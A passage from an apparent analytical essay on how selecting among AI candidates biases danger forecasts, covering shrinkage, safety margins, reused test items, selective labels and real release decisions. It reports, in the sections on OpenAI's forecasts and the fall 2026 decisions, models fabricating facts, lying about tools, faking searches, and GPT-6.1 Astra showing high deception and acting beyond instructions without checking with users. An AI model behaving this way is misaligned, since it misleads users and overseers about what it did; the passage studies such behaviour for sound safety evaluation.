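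A developer with independent tests doesn't need to demand a perfect record. With 20 tests, requiring 15 passes gives 99% reliability and keeps nearly all the acceptable models, whereas requiring all 20 keeps only 36% of them. If the tests have a correlation of 0.3, even a perfect record on 20 gives only 86% reliability. Pollanen doesn't extend this allowance for failed tests to requirements that are essential in their own right. A model that fails the only test for help with biological weapons shouldn't be cleared because it passed the tests on cyberattacks.

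These numbers are calculated from a mathematical model, not measured at real release gates. They depend heavily on the assumed pool, which has 100 unacceptable models for each acceptable one. If the pool had equal numbers of each, four independent tests would reach 99% reliability. The correlation is between the hidden tendencies of models of the same kind, so a developer can't read it directly from a table of benchmark scores.

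Guessing this correlation is risky. Pollanen considers a team with 500 checkpoints, 10 of them acceptable, and 12 tests that each checkpoint must pass. If the correlation is 0.2, as the team assumes, reliability is 94% and the expected number of wrongful releases is 0.4. If the correlation is actually 0.4, reliability falls to 62% and expected wrongful releases rise to 4.3.

In tests for dangerous capabilities, weak elicitation is an obvious source of correlation. If the testers can't get a model to use its tools properly, it may fail a dozen dangerous tasks for the same reason, and a thirteenth task given in the same way would add little evidence of safety. Testing with a different elicitation method could add much more.

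In principle, a developer could measure a gate's reliability directly, without assuming a correlation, by running the gate on models already known to be acceptable or unacceptable. But to confirm 99% reliability for the pool above, choosing from a shortlist of 20 gates, the developer would need about 221,000 unacceptable models, even if none of them passed and the gate passed at least 30% of the acceptable ones. Nobody has that many independent frontier models. Pollanen's reliability figure also applies to a model drawn at random before testing, so reliability can be lower if the developer chooses the most useful of the models that pass.

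### When a predecessor's luck makes approval harder

These remedies aim to prevent a candidate model from being approved because of a lucky test result. Chen and Li's finding that reused test items can protect against bad updates is different because there the old model is the one with the lucky result.

Their test uses only the items that exactly one of the two models gets right. It counts how many of these the new model gets right, then calculates how often flipping a fair coin once per item would give at least that many heads. If there are 15 such items, the new model must get at least 12 right to be approved at the 5% level. Selection tends to favor an old model that happened to do well on these items, which makes the new model less likely to reach 12.

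Chen and Li tried this on 48 updates to models that sort bank customers' messages. Half the updates used balanced training data, and half used narrow data meant to cause harm. Of the 24 balanced updates, 22 passed the test, and none of the narrow ones did. In a second set of experiments, on word forms, 26 of 32 balanced updates passed, as did one of 32 narrow ones. That narrow update seems to have been a real improvement. Across these and earlier experiments, the old models' scores were 1.3 to 3.3 points too high, and reusing the items made the updates' gains look 1.1 to 1.8 points smaller than they were.

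The guarantee requires more than fixing the possible updates in advance. The items must be independent draws from the same source, and the developer must have picked the old model for having the most right answers, using the same scoring as the later comparison. Chen and Li show that the guarantee can fail if the developer also uses the reused items to choose the new model. In their example, two possible updates are each exactly as good as the old model. On 19 items, either one alone has a 2.8% chance of wrongful approval, but choosing the better-scoring of the two raises the chance to 5.3%, just over the limit.

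The theorem covers the claim that a new model is better than the old one. Developers often want to claim only that the new model is about as safe. Chen and Li's test can't do this job, since it approves an equally safe successor at most 5% of the time. That claim needs a non-inferiority test with a tolerance, and the proof doesn't carry over directly because a new model that agrees with the old one on nearly every item can pass such a test even if it does worse on most of the items where they differ. Selection can affect how many of those items there are.

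The old model's luck would still usually count against the new one, as it did on average in the experiments. But Chen and Li also construct a case in which a new model that is worse than the old one looks slightly less bad on the reused items than it really is. By their formula, the distortion is tiny, at most the real gap divided by the number of items, but it means that reuse doesn't always make a worse successor look even worse than it is.

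Luck in choosing the new model matters more than luck in choosing the old one. In the worked example, the lowest of four forecasts is on average 3.7 points too low, and the lowest of sixteen is 6.4 points too low. If the old model was the best of four and the new one is the best of sixteen, from similar pools with independent errors, the old model's error offsets only part of the new model's, and the new model looks on average 2.7 points safer by comparison than it really is.

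A true claim that a new model is as safe as the old one can still mislead if the old model was more dangerous than its score indicated. When candidates had an average true danger of 60, the best-scoring of four had an average forecast of 49.7 but an average true danger of 53.4. A successor with a true danger of 53.4 would be as safe as that model and still exceed the threshold of 50.

This matters for the EU's Code of Practice, which treats some models as "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, companies don't have to publish summaries of their safety documents for such models. The encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* adds that "similarly safe" models can also be exempt from independent external evaluation, and that similar benchmark performance is one of the criteria. The earlier model must already have been shown to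 comply with the Code, which reduces the lucky-predecessor problem if that assessment was sound. But if a company takes the lack of a significant difference as evidence of similar performance, it is using the no-detected-harm rule, and a small or noisy benchmark will make the exemption easier to get.

Small tolerated differences can also add up. If each new model may be 3 points more dangerous than the last, five releases can raise true danger from 40 to 55 without any of them breaking the rule. Zhang and colleagues suggest comparing every release with one fixed reference model, or setting a total tolerance that successive releases use up.

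## Correcting a forecast and setting a safety margin

A developer can't always run a fresh test, because the model may not exist yet or the test items may have run out. It can still correct its forecast by shrinkage, which moves an estimate toward the average of comparable cases and moves noisier estimates further. Shrinkage removes the expected underestimate if the developer knows enough about the comparable cases. The developer also needs a safety margin to keep the chance of a dangerous model low.

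### The shrinkage formula

Smith and Winkler proposed this remedy when they named the optimizer's curse. If true danger and forecast errors are both normally distributed, the formula is:

adjusted forecast = w × forecast + (1 − w) × pool average

w = (spread of true danger)² ÷ [(spread of true danger)² + (forecast error)²]

In the worked example, w is 64 ÷ (64 + 36), or 0.64. A forecast of 45 becomes 0.64 × 45 + 0.36 × 60 = 50.4 if the pool averages 60, and 43.2 if it averages 40. Comparing raw forecasts with the threshold is equivalent to setting w to 1, which is right only if the forecasts have no error or the spread of true danger is enormous.

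The lowest of four forecasts from a pool averaging 60 is 49.7 on average. The formula corrects this to 53.4, which is the chosen candidate's average true danger. For the lowest of sixteen, it corrects 42.3 to 48.7, which also matches the true average. The formula works for both without including the number of candidates, because a wider search produces a lower winning forecast and the formula raises lower forecasts by more points.

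*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer*, a 2019 blog post, proves that this works in general. In the proof, an adjusted forecast is the average true danger of all the candidates that could have produced the forecasts the developer sees. The developer chooses using only those forecasts, so its choice of a particular candidate adds no information. The chosen candidate's true danger minus its adjusted forecast therefore averages zero, as it does for every other candidate.

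The post also shows that choosing the candidate with the lowest adjusted forecast does at least as well on average as any other rule that uses the same forecasts, because that candidate has the lowest expected true danger.

The proof that the adjusted forecasts have no bias holds only if the developer assumes the real spread of true danger. Assuming a very wide spread makes w almost 1 and barely changes the raw forecasts. That is correct if candidates really vary that much, because errors would then rarely decide which one came out lowest. But if the developer assumes a spread of 16 points when the real one is 8, the adjustment raises the average forecast for the winner of four candidates from 49.7 to only 51.0, while the true average is 53.4. According to the post, assuming too wide a spread is likely to be the usual mistake, because people who know little tend to assume a wide range.

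### A correct average and a small risk

Suppose the developer proceeds whenever the adjusted forecast is below 50. In a pool averaging 60, the raw forecast must then be below 44.4, because 0.64 × 44.4 + 0.36 × 60 is 50. In a pool averaging 40, the limit is 55.6. This is above the threshold of 50 because a raw forecast of 55 in such a safe pool is probably too high.

A candidate right at either limit has a 50% chance of being over the threshold. The adjusted forecast is only an average, and in the worked example the true danger varies around it with a standard deviation of 4.8 points (the square root of 64 × 36 ÷ 100). To keep each candidate's chance of exceeding 50 to at most 5%, the adjusted forecast has to be 1.645 × 4.8, or 7.9 points, below the threshold. The limit on the adjusted forecast is then 42.1, and the limits on the raw forecast are lower still in a dangerous pool:

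| Pool average | Highest forecast, adjusted forecast under 50 | Candidates that pass | Passing candidates over 50 | Highest forecast, at most 5% chance of exceeding 50 | Candidates that pass | Passing candidates over 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 55.6 | 94% | 7% | 43.3 | 63% | 1% |
| 50 | 50.0 | 50% | 20% | 37.7 | 11% | 2% |
| 60 | 44.4 | 6% | 31% | 32.0 | 0.3% | 3% |

In the pool averaging 60, the candidates that pass the first rule have an average true danger of 47.2, so the developer is right that they are safe on average, but nearly a third of them are over the threshold. In the pool averaging 40, the first rule lets through a larger share of dangerous candidates than the uncorrected gate at 50 (7% instead of 4%), because the correction loosens the gate.

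The right rule depends on how harm rises with danger. If each extra point did the same amount of harm, the developer would need only the average. A threshold implies that harm becomes much worse beyond it, so the spread matters too. If two candidates both have an adjusted forecast of 46, but the remaining uncertainty is 2 points for one and 8 for the other, their chances of exceeding 50 are 2% and 31%.

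### Weighing a wrongful go against a wrongful stop

The figure of 5% is a convention. A developer could instead derive the limit from the costs of its two possible mistakes. Proceeding is worthwhile if the chance that the candidate is over the threshold, times the cost of a wrongful go, is less than the chance that it is under the threshold, times the cost of a wrongful stop. Rearranged, this gives:

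highest acceptable chance = cost of a wrongful stop ÷ (cost of a wrongful stop + cost of a wrongful go)

For the worked example, the formula gives these limits:

| Cost of a wrongful go, compared with a wrongful stop | Highest acceptable chance of exceeding 50 | Highest forecast, pool averaging 40 | Highest forecast, pool averaging 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 55.6 | 44.4 |
| 4 times | 20% | 49.3 | 38.1 |
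| 19 times | 5% | 43.3 | 32.0 |
| 99 times | 1% | 38.2 | 26.9 |
| 999 times | 0.1% | 32.4 | 21.2 |

The safety margin is the difference between 50 and each of these figures. In the pool averaging 60, it grows from 5.6 points when a wrongful go and a wrongful no-go are equally bad to 28.8 when a wrongful go is 999 times as bad. The EU Code requires a margin but doesn't set its size, and this is one way to calculate it. The last rows are less reliable than the first because they depend on the normal curve being accurate far from its center, where a developer has almost no data.

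An uncorrected gate lets through any candidate with a forecast just under 50, even though a candidate from the pool averaging 60 with that forecast has a 77% chance of being over the threshold. By the formula, letting that candidate through makes sense only if a wrongful stop is at least 3.4 times as bad as a wrongful go. A developer that ignores the pool is acting on that ratio, which hardly anyone would defend for biological weapons.

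More testing can make the margin smaller. If the forecast error were 3 points instead of 6, the 5% rule in the pool averaging 60 would allow forecasts up to 43.3 instead of 32.0, and about 2.5% of candidates would pass instead of 0.3%. The developer could also run extra tests only on candidates with low forecasts. In the same pool, with an error of 6 points, a candidate with a forecast of 40 has a 28% chance of truly exceeding 50. If a second test with independent error also gives 40, the chance falls to 7%.

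### The objection that nobody knows the pool

All of these corrections require assuming an average and a spread for the pool before seeing the forecast. Statisticians call this assumption a prior. If the prior is wrong, correcting the forecast can be worse than leaving it alone.

New models are usually more capable than the ones before them, so a pool average taken from earlier models can easily be too low. Suppose a developer uses its earlier models' average of 40 as the pool average, but the new generation averages 60. Requiring an adjusted forecast under 50 then sets the gate at a raw forecast of 55.6. A third of the new candidates pass, and 71% of those are over the threshold, compared with 53% at an uncorrected gate of 50. The 5% rule also fails, because 27% of the candidates that pass its gate of 43.3 are over the threshold.

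Effective altruists, who try to do the most good with limited money and time, have argued about the same problem in choosing charities. Luke Muehlhauser (2011), in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, called the Bayesian solution "rather straightforward", but some commenters on the post were less sure. One couldn't see what prior to use, and another pointed out that the adjusted estimates still depend on prior estimates, so the method might simply hide old mistakes.

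Christian Smith, who had worked on the main cost-effectiveness analyses at the charity evaluator GiveWell, made the fullest case against the solution in 2019. In *The Optimizer’s Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions*, he accepts that it may be excellent for organizations with plenty of data on their predictions and the outcomes. Charities seldom have such data. He regards the solution as a "wrong-way reduction" when the data is missing, using David Chapman's term for replacing a hard problem with a simple method that needs something even harder to get.

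Christian Smith also rejects the usual substitutes for data. One is to treat all possibilities as equally likely. This works well enough if you know a friend is at a coffee shop one block away but not in which direction. It works badly if a vitamin has been shown to help at one dose and a charity hands out three times as much, because ignorance about the larger dose doesn't make benefit and harm equally likely. Another substitute is intuition. GiveWell's co-founder Holden Karnofsky argued that a gut feeling may give a better prior than a formula because it draws on far more information. Smith agrees that intuitions matter, but sees using them this way as ordinary critical thinking described in mathematical terms.

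His objection applies to AI developers, who have no published record comparing predicted with actual dangerous capabilities. Numbers like 44.4 and 32.0 are therefore more precise than a real developer could justify.

Dropping the prior and using the raw forecast still amounts to assuming an extremely wide spread of true danger, and few people would choose that assumption if they had to state it. Even a rough prior can show the direction of the error. A developer that expects most candidates in a new generation to be over the threshold has good reason to suspect that a low forecast is too low, even if it can't say by how many points.

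Christian Smith offers less formal suggestions, which are to learn more about the subject, test models where feedback is quick, and prefer options that look good from several independent angles. His example of the last is bed nets against malaria. They reduced deaths in trials, malaria tends to decline where people receive them, and their insecticide is known to kill mosquitoes. For a planned training run, a developer could compare a scaling forecast with expert judgment and tests of a smaller model. This would help most if the three methods tended to be wrong in different ways.

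### Estimating the pool from the forecasts

A hierarchical model treats the pool average as another unknown and estimates it along with the candidates' values. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* describes the result as shrinking each estimate toward a weighted average of the prior guess and the mean of the current estimates.

Suppose the developer expects a pool average of 40, with a standard deviation of 10 points, and then gets four forecasts that average 60. Their mean has a standard deviation of 5 points around the pool average, so it gets four times the weight of the initial guess, and the new estimate of the pool average is 56. The highest acceptable forecast is 46.6 if the adjusted forecast must be under 50, and 33.6 under the 5% rule. Both are close to the correct figures for a pool averaging 60, although the developer's initial guess was 20 points too low.

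The forecasts can also help show how much the candidates really differ. A comment under Muehlhauser's post describes a game with ten boxes of gold coins. Each label shows the number of coins in the box plus the difference between two dice rolls. The first box is labeled 50 and uses one-sided dice, so it holds 50 coins. The other nine use twenty-sided dice, and their labels are 53, 52, 37, 60, 44, 36, 56, 45 and 54. The box labeled 60 looks best, but each of the nine holds 45 coins.

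A player who knows the dice could work out that the noise has a variance of 66.5. The nine labels have a variance of 71.5, which leaves only 5 for real differences between the boxes. The estimated w is therefore 5 ÷ 71.5, or 0.07, and the label of 60 shrinks to 49.4, just below the 50 coins in the first box. The player chooses correctly, but nine labels are too few to estimate a spread reliably, and a developer with four candidates would have even less data.

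More elaborate models let the amount of shrinkage vary. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025) presents one for companies that run many online experiments and launch the changes that seem to work. It sets the prior variance for each experiment by adjusting a shared scale with a factor specific to that experiment. This factor has an inverse-gamma distribution, which makes unusually large true effects more plausible than they would be under a normal distribution. The method therefore shrinks extreme results proportionally less than the simple formula does. In simulations and in real experiments at Meta, it had less bias and gave more reliable ranges than existing methods.

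For danger forecasts, less shrinkage helps if a forecast is extremely low because the model really is unusual, but it makes the error worse if the forecast is low because the test broke.

### Rules that don't need an exact prior

A developer can also calculate the limit for every pool it considers plausible and see whether the decision changes. If the pool average could be anywhere from 40 to 60, the highest forecast the 5% rule allows is between 32.0 and 43.3. Whatever the average is, a forecast of 30 passes and one of 45 fails. The developer needs to decide which pool is right, gather more evidence or use the strictest limit only if the forecast falls between the two limits.

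Ben-Haim asks where the probabilities for a Bayesian correction are supposed to come from, and proposes a rule that doesn't need them. The decision maker sets a minimum requirement and picks the option that can tolerate the largest error and still meet it. For danger, the rule is:

robustness = (threshold − forecast) ÷ error scale

In the earlier example, candidate A has a forecast of 44 with an error of 6 points, and candidate B has a forecast of 46 with an error of 2. A's robustness is 1 and B's is 2, so the developer chooses B, as it would after shrinkage. This ranking depends on the threshold, and A would be more robust if the threshold were below 47.

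Ben-Haim shows that under some conditions the more robust option is also more likely to meet the requirement, even if nobody knows the probabilities. But the rule does not use what the developer knows about the pool. A forecast of 40 with an error of 6 points has a robustness of 1.7 in any pool, but the chance that the true value exceeds 50 is 2% in a pool averaging 40 and 28% in one averaging 60. The rule is better suited to comparing candidates than to deciding how much robustness is enough.

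### Heavy tails and shared error

Simple shrinkage assumes that errors follow a normal curve, so it badly understates the risk in the earlier example, where a software fault makes 1% of forecasts another 30 points too low. For a forecast of 25 in a pool averaging 60, it gives a corrected forecast of 37.6 and a 0.5% chance that the true score exceeds 50. Allowing for the fault raises that chance to about 74%. A developer that gets a surprisingly good forecast should look for a broken test before applying any formula.

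Shrinkage also leaves most of any shared error in place. If every forecast is 4 points too low and the developer uses a fixed prior, the adjusted forecasts are still 2.6 points too low. With the hierarchical model and four candidates, they are 3.7 points too low, because the same error lowers the model's estimate of the pool average. Estimating the pool average from current forecasts protects the developer against an outdated prior, but gives less protection against shared error than a good fixed prior would. An independent source for the pool average, such as direct tests of the previous generation, would help as long as it didn't have the same flaw.

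### Checking a forecast with the same scaling model

A developer might try to avoid relying on a prior by making a second forecast for the chosen candidate. If the second forecast is unbiased and its errors are independent of the first forecast's errors, the selection effect disappears. A second forecast from the same scaling model may not meet either condition.

Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, examined a similar practice. Researchers often fit a model to past data, use it to find a better policy, and then estimate the improvement with a model of the same kind. Of 55 papers in *Management Science* with this kind of analysis, 53 evaluated their policies this way, and 35 used exactly the same model for both steps. Many defended the result on the grounds that the model was accurate or its estimates were stable.

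Bastani and colleagues tested the method on deciding where to settle refugees. Earlier studies had predicted who would find work in which place, and estimated that better matching would raise employment by 22% to 75%. Their simulation imitated the American data, with 43 locations, but made the chance of a job depend on the person and the place separately. With every location full, no matching could beat random assignment. The standard method still produced estimated gains of around 60%. A version that refitted the model to resampled data also produced substantial, stable estimated gains.

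The simulation doesn't prove that the reported gains were imaginary. After Bastani and colleagues shared their criticism, one of the original teams re-estimated its gains from actual outcomes, without a predictive model.

Splitting the data may not help, as a simple example in the paper shows. Suppose performance rises steadily to 100 as a setting goes from 0 to 0.99, then falls to zero at 1. A straight line fits this with a typical error of only about 6 points. But the line is highest at 1, where it predicts 99.5 and actual performance is zero. A second line fitted to fresh data would give the same prediction there, because the error comes from using a straight line.

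Bastani and colleagues prove that this can happen even if the correct formula is among those the model could fit. The cause is then regularization, a family of techniques, including shrinkage, that keep a model from fitting noise. If nearly all past refugees went to one city, the data can't show whether a personal trait helps people everywhere or only in that city. A regularized model attributes part of the benefit to each explanation, so it wrongly predicts that some people would do better elsewhere, and refitting it produces the same error.

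A scaling model can fail in the same way, because a developer uses it to judge runs that are larger than the ones it was fitted to, or that use different data. Suppose half of the error variance in the worked example comes from chance variation in the small runs, and half from a wrong formula that misjudges each candidate differently. The developer picks the candidate with the lowest of four forecasts, from a pool averaging 60, then makes a second forecast with the same formula and a new set of small models. The first forecast averages 49.7 and the second 51.6, while the true danger averages 53.4. The second forecast removes only half of the bias, but it is close enough to the first that the agreement could reassure the developer.

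Real scaling laws show some sign of this. For the largest Delphi model, adding bigger training runs barely improved the ordinary law's forecast, but van Adrichem and colleagues' hints improved it a lot.

Bastani and colleagues recommend evaluating a policy on actual outcomes. In the refugee problem, this means using only the people whom the agency sent where the new policy would have sent them, and weighting their results to represent everyone. The estimate is unbiased if the original assignment was random with known probabilities, but it is noisy when there are 43 locations. A planned training run has no outcomes yet, so the closest equivalent is to test an early checkpoint directly. Until then, a forecast from a different kind of model is a better check than refitting the first model.

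### Corrections that make decisions worse

Removing bias usually adds noise, and a noisier estimate can lead to worse decisions. Berman and colleagues compared several corrections for experiments in which someone chooses the option with the best result. The uncorrected estimate performed best when the options differed a lot, and cross-fitting did best when they were similar. Cross-fitting chooses an option using one part of the data, estimates its value using the other, then swaps the parts and averages the estimates. When the differences were moderate, resampling methods often had the smallest typical error, but they were sensitive to settings that the user has to choose.

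*The optimizer's curse* lists the bootstrap as a remedy, alongside hierarchical models. The developer treats its forecasts as the true values, adds simulated errors to them, picks the candidate with the lowest result, and records how far that result falls below the candidate's assumed true value. After many repetitions, it adds the average shortfall to its lowest real forecast. In the worked example with four candidates, this adds about 3.2 points, when the right amount is 3.7. The correction is too small because the forecasts are more spread out than the true values, so the simulation makes the candidates look easier to tell apart than they are.

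Berman and colleagues warn especially about corrections when a company is deciding whether to replace an existing option. A correction can add so much noise that the company can no longer be confident the new option is better, and it may then reject a real improvement. Suppose a developer uses half of its test items to choose a candidate and the other half for a final check. If all of the error comes from the limited number of items, the error in the final check rises from 6 points to about 8.5. A rule that requires danger to be significantly below 50 then allows results only up to 36.0, instead of 40.1, and a safe candidate at 44 passes 17% of the time instead of 26%. A developer that considers a wrongful go 19 times as bad as a wrongful stop may accept the lower pass rate, but it might do better to pay for more test items.

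It is also a mistake to correct the same forecast twice, which can easily happen if the forecasting team has already shrunk it toward the pool's average. In a pool averaging 40, shrinkage lowers a raw forecast of 58 to 51.5, which is over the threshold. If the safety team doesn't know the forecast has been corrected and shrinks it again, the figure falls to 47.4 and the candidate passes.

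## What past decisions can reveal about the bias

To correct its forecasts, a developer needs to know how large their errors usually are. It can learn this from past decisions by comparing each forecast with how dangerous the model turned out to be, but only for the candidates it approved. If it cancels a training run because of a high forecast, there is no model to test, so it never learns whether the forecast was too high.

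Researchers call this the selective labels problem. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) explains it with bail decisions. A court learns whether a defendant fails to return for trial only if the judge releases them. Released defendants aren't a random sample of all defendants, so it is hard to evaluate a method that predicts who will return.

The same thing happens to a developer's record in the worked example. If the pool's average true danger is 50, half the candidates pass the gate:

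| Candidates | Average forecast | Average true danger | Average error | Result known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | 42.0 | 44.9 | −2.9 | yes |
| Stopped | 58.0 | 55.1 | +2.9 | no |
| All | 50.0 | 50.0 | 0 | no |

The forecasts are unbiased, but someone who sees only the candidates that passed would think the forecasters were too optimistic. Suppose the developer draws that conclusion and adds 2.9 points to every forecast. The candidates that then pass are on average only 0.7 points more dangerous than their corrected forecasts, so the correction works quite well for this pool. But if the next generation averages 60, the corrected forecasts for the candidates that pass are still 3.5 points too low on average.

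A developer can also use the same record to estimate how true danger changes with the forecast. In this pool, candidates with a forecast of 30 have an average true danger of 37.2, and those with a forecast of 40 average 43.6. True danger therefore rises by an average of 0.64 points for each extra point of forecast, which is the weight w in the shrinkage formula. The gate doesn't distort this relationship if the forecast alone decides which candidates pass, because candidates with the same forecast then either all pass or all fail. The developer could therefore learn the right amount of shrinkage from the candidates that passed.

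Decisions also depend on things that nobody writes down. Suppose the reviewers form their own impression of each candidate, which is as accurate as the forecast and has independent errors. They approve a candidate if the average of the two figures is below 50, but they record only the forecast. A candidate with a forecast of 55 passes only if the reviewers' impression is below 45. The candidates that pass with that forecast have an average true danger of 48.5, whereas all candidates with a forecast of 55 average 53.2. A developer that later relied on this record would wrongly conclude that a forecast of 55 is usually safe.

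When decision-makers disagree, their decisions can provide some of the missing outcomes. For example, some judges release defendants whom others would have jailed. According to *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018), the method of Lakkaraju and colleagues concentrates on such disagreements. The paper's own method uses cases where experts decide consistently, on the assumption that consistency is a sign of being right.

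Both ideas would be hard to apply to frontier models. Courts have many judges and thousands of cases, but an AI company may have one committee and a few major decisions a year. Its experts may also agree because they have all seen the same tests, in which case weak elicitation would mislead them all.

### Published forecasts of dangerous capabilities

No developer appears to have published a numerical forecast of a model's dangerous capability alongside the later result. OpenAI came close in August 2026, when it warned that Astra might reach the Critical level in cybersecurity, and the next month it confirmed that Astra had. Given suitable tools, a model at that level can find unknown security holes in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them, without a human directing each step.

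OpenAI's warning was right, but it didn't include a number, so there is no error to calculate. OpenAI had also already tested the model for several days before giving the warning. The optimizer's curse applies to forecasts low enough to let a model through, and this one wasn't. A worrying forecast leads to more tests, while a reassuring one may not, so correct warnings are easier to find in the public record than missed dangers.

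Anthropic's public record has a similar gap. Since February 2026 its policy has included risk reports, which Anthropic says quantify risk across the models it has deployed. That leaves out any candidates it rejected. Evaluation results can also be too low. In 2024 the company disclosed that some of its evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. It thought the risk of a substantial underestimate was low. But if a forecast and a later test both miss the same ability, they will match even though both are wrong.

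Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares outside forecasters' predictions with actual benchmark scores. The forecasts were too low on two benchmarks. On Cybench, a test of cybersecurity skills, the median forecast was 62% and the actual score was 82%. On OSWorld, which covers simple computer tasks, forecasters predicted 60% and the result was 72.6%. They were about right on RE-Bench, which tests AI research skills, and on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, where they predicted 40% and the result was 40.7%.

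The forecasters were predicting AI progress in general, and no developer was using their answers to decide whether to train a particular model. The Cybench result therefore doesn't measure the optimizer's curse, but it does show that a forecast of a score related to danger can be 20 points too low within a year.

### OpenAI's forecasts of misbehavior

The best-documented comparison of forecasts and results covers how often a model misbehaves rather than what it can do. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues take real conversations with an earlier OpenAI model, remove the last answer from each and have a new model write a replacement. Another model then checks the new answers for 20 kinds of misbehavior. The share of bad answers is the forecast for the new model. If OpenAI releases that model, the researchers run the same checks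 on its real conversations.

These are some of the results for GPT-5.4, in incidents per 100,000 answers:

| Misbehavior | Rate for the previous model | Forecast | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
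| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

Most forecasts across three releases were within a factor of two to five of the real rate. The forecast for calculator hacking, in which a model uses a web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search, was too low by a factor of 21. When the rate of a kind of content that OpenAI prohibits changed by at least half, the forecasting method predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's usual tests with difficult prompts. But for GPT-5.4, the method was no better on average than assuming that nothing would change from the previous model.

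Of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4, 12 were too low, 7 were too high and one was right to the published precision. All nine that were off by more than a factor of 1.5 were too low. Underestimates are the errors that a developer should worry about. Selection could cause this skew towards them, because OpenAI has used these simulations to inform release decisions and can check the forecasts only for models it releases.

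But differences between the simulation and the real product, such as how the model's tools behaved, explain the errors better. When Williams and colleagues ran the simulation with GPT-5.4's own conversations, which gave them the right questions and the right model, the biggest errors remained and came mostly from these differences. Without them, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Such differences would affect forecasts for a rejected model too. The 20 forecasts also all concern one release decision, so they can't show what happens on average when a developer approves some models and rejects others.

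OpenAI has since extended the method to its own employees' use of a coding tool, and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on forecasting misaligned behavior this way. Internal use could supply results for models the company never sells, but not for models it considers too dangerous to use even internally.

### Two decisions in the fall of 2026

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model showed high levels of deception. It was also willing to go beyond its instructions without checking with the user. *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes these as failures of safety and alignment, including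 honesty.

OpenAI based this decision on how a finished model behaved, not on a forecast of dangerous capabilities, so the decision can't be used to measure the optimizer's curse in such forecasts. The public will never use the model, so nobody will learn from public use how often it would have deceived people, or whether the tests made it look worse than it was. OpenAI could still investigate by testing the model again.

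OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed seven weeks later, on 17 November. The newer model may simply be better. An outsider would need to know how many versions OpenAI tested in between, and whether it reused the same test items, to judge how much luck could have contributed to the newer model's results.

Anthropic's decision, which Lotz (2026) reported on 30 November in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, came before training. In a passage of the essay quoted by StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Dario Amodei explains that Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the security of the model's weights and the quality of its alignment. No incident or credible concern about one prompted the delay.

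Anthropic was judging its own precautions here, and the passage doesn't mention a forecast of the model's capabilities. The company postponed the run instead of canceling it, so there should eventually be a model to test. A forecast made in November could then be compared with the result, although any changes to the training plan during the delay would make the comparison less reliable.

### When every forecast is too low

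Forecasters have recently tended to underestimate AI progress as a whole. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions, including Todd's own. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but were still too slow, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Some of the misses were large:

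| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

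Todd's two benchmark forecasts were higher than most people's. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve an open mathematics problem of the kind that carries a Millennium Prize in about 2054. OpenAI published an AI system's solution to one such problem in September 2026.

The optimizer's curse can't explain these errors, because the results became known whether the forecasts were high or low. For example, nobody called off FrontierMath because of a forecast. Todd blames the forecasting method. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, and Todd's forecasts were often halfway between the faster and slower trends. Todd also underestimated how quickly a low score can rise, since going from 2% to 4% can take as much progress as going from 10% to 20%. Todd corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and then made more accurate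 forecasts.

Other people made the opposite error. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of very rapid progress, predicted faster progress than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had reached roughly 65% of the scenario's pace, which they later revised to about 75%. So the shared error depends on who is forecasting. The results on Todd's list are also weaker evidence than their number suggests, because faster AI progress in general would raise most of them together.

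A developer whose danger forecasts are too low for this sort of reason will underestimate the candidates it stops as well as those it approves. This table shows the difference in the worked example with a pool average of 50. The gaps use unrounded figures:

| Source of error | Average error, passed | Average error, stopped | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate-specific error only | −2.9 | +2.9 | 5.7 |
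| Every forecast 4 points too low, no other error | −4.0 | −4.0 | 0 |
| Both | −6.0 | −0.2 | 5.9 |

The developer can see from the candidates that passed that its forecasts are too low, but not how much of the gap comes from an error shared by all forecasts and how much from the selection effect. Adding 4 points to each forecast would remove the shared error but not the selection effect. To tell these apart, the developer also needs results from candidates it rejected.

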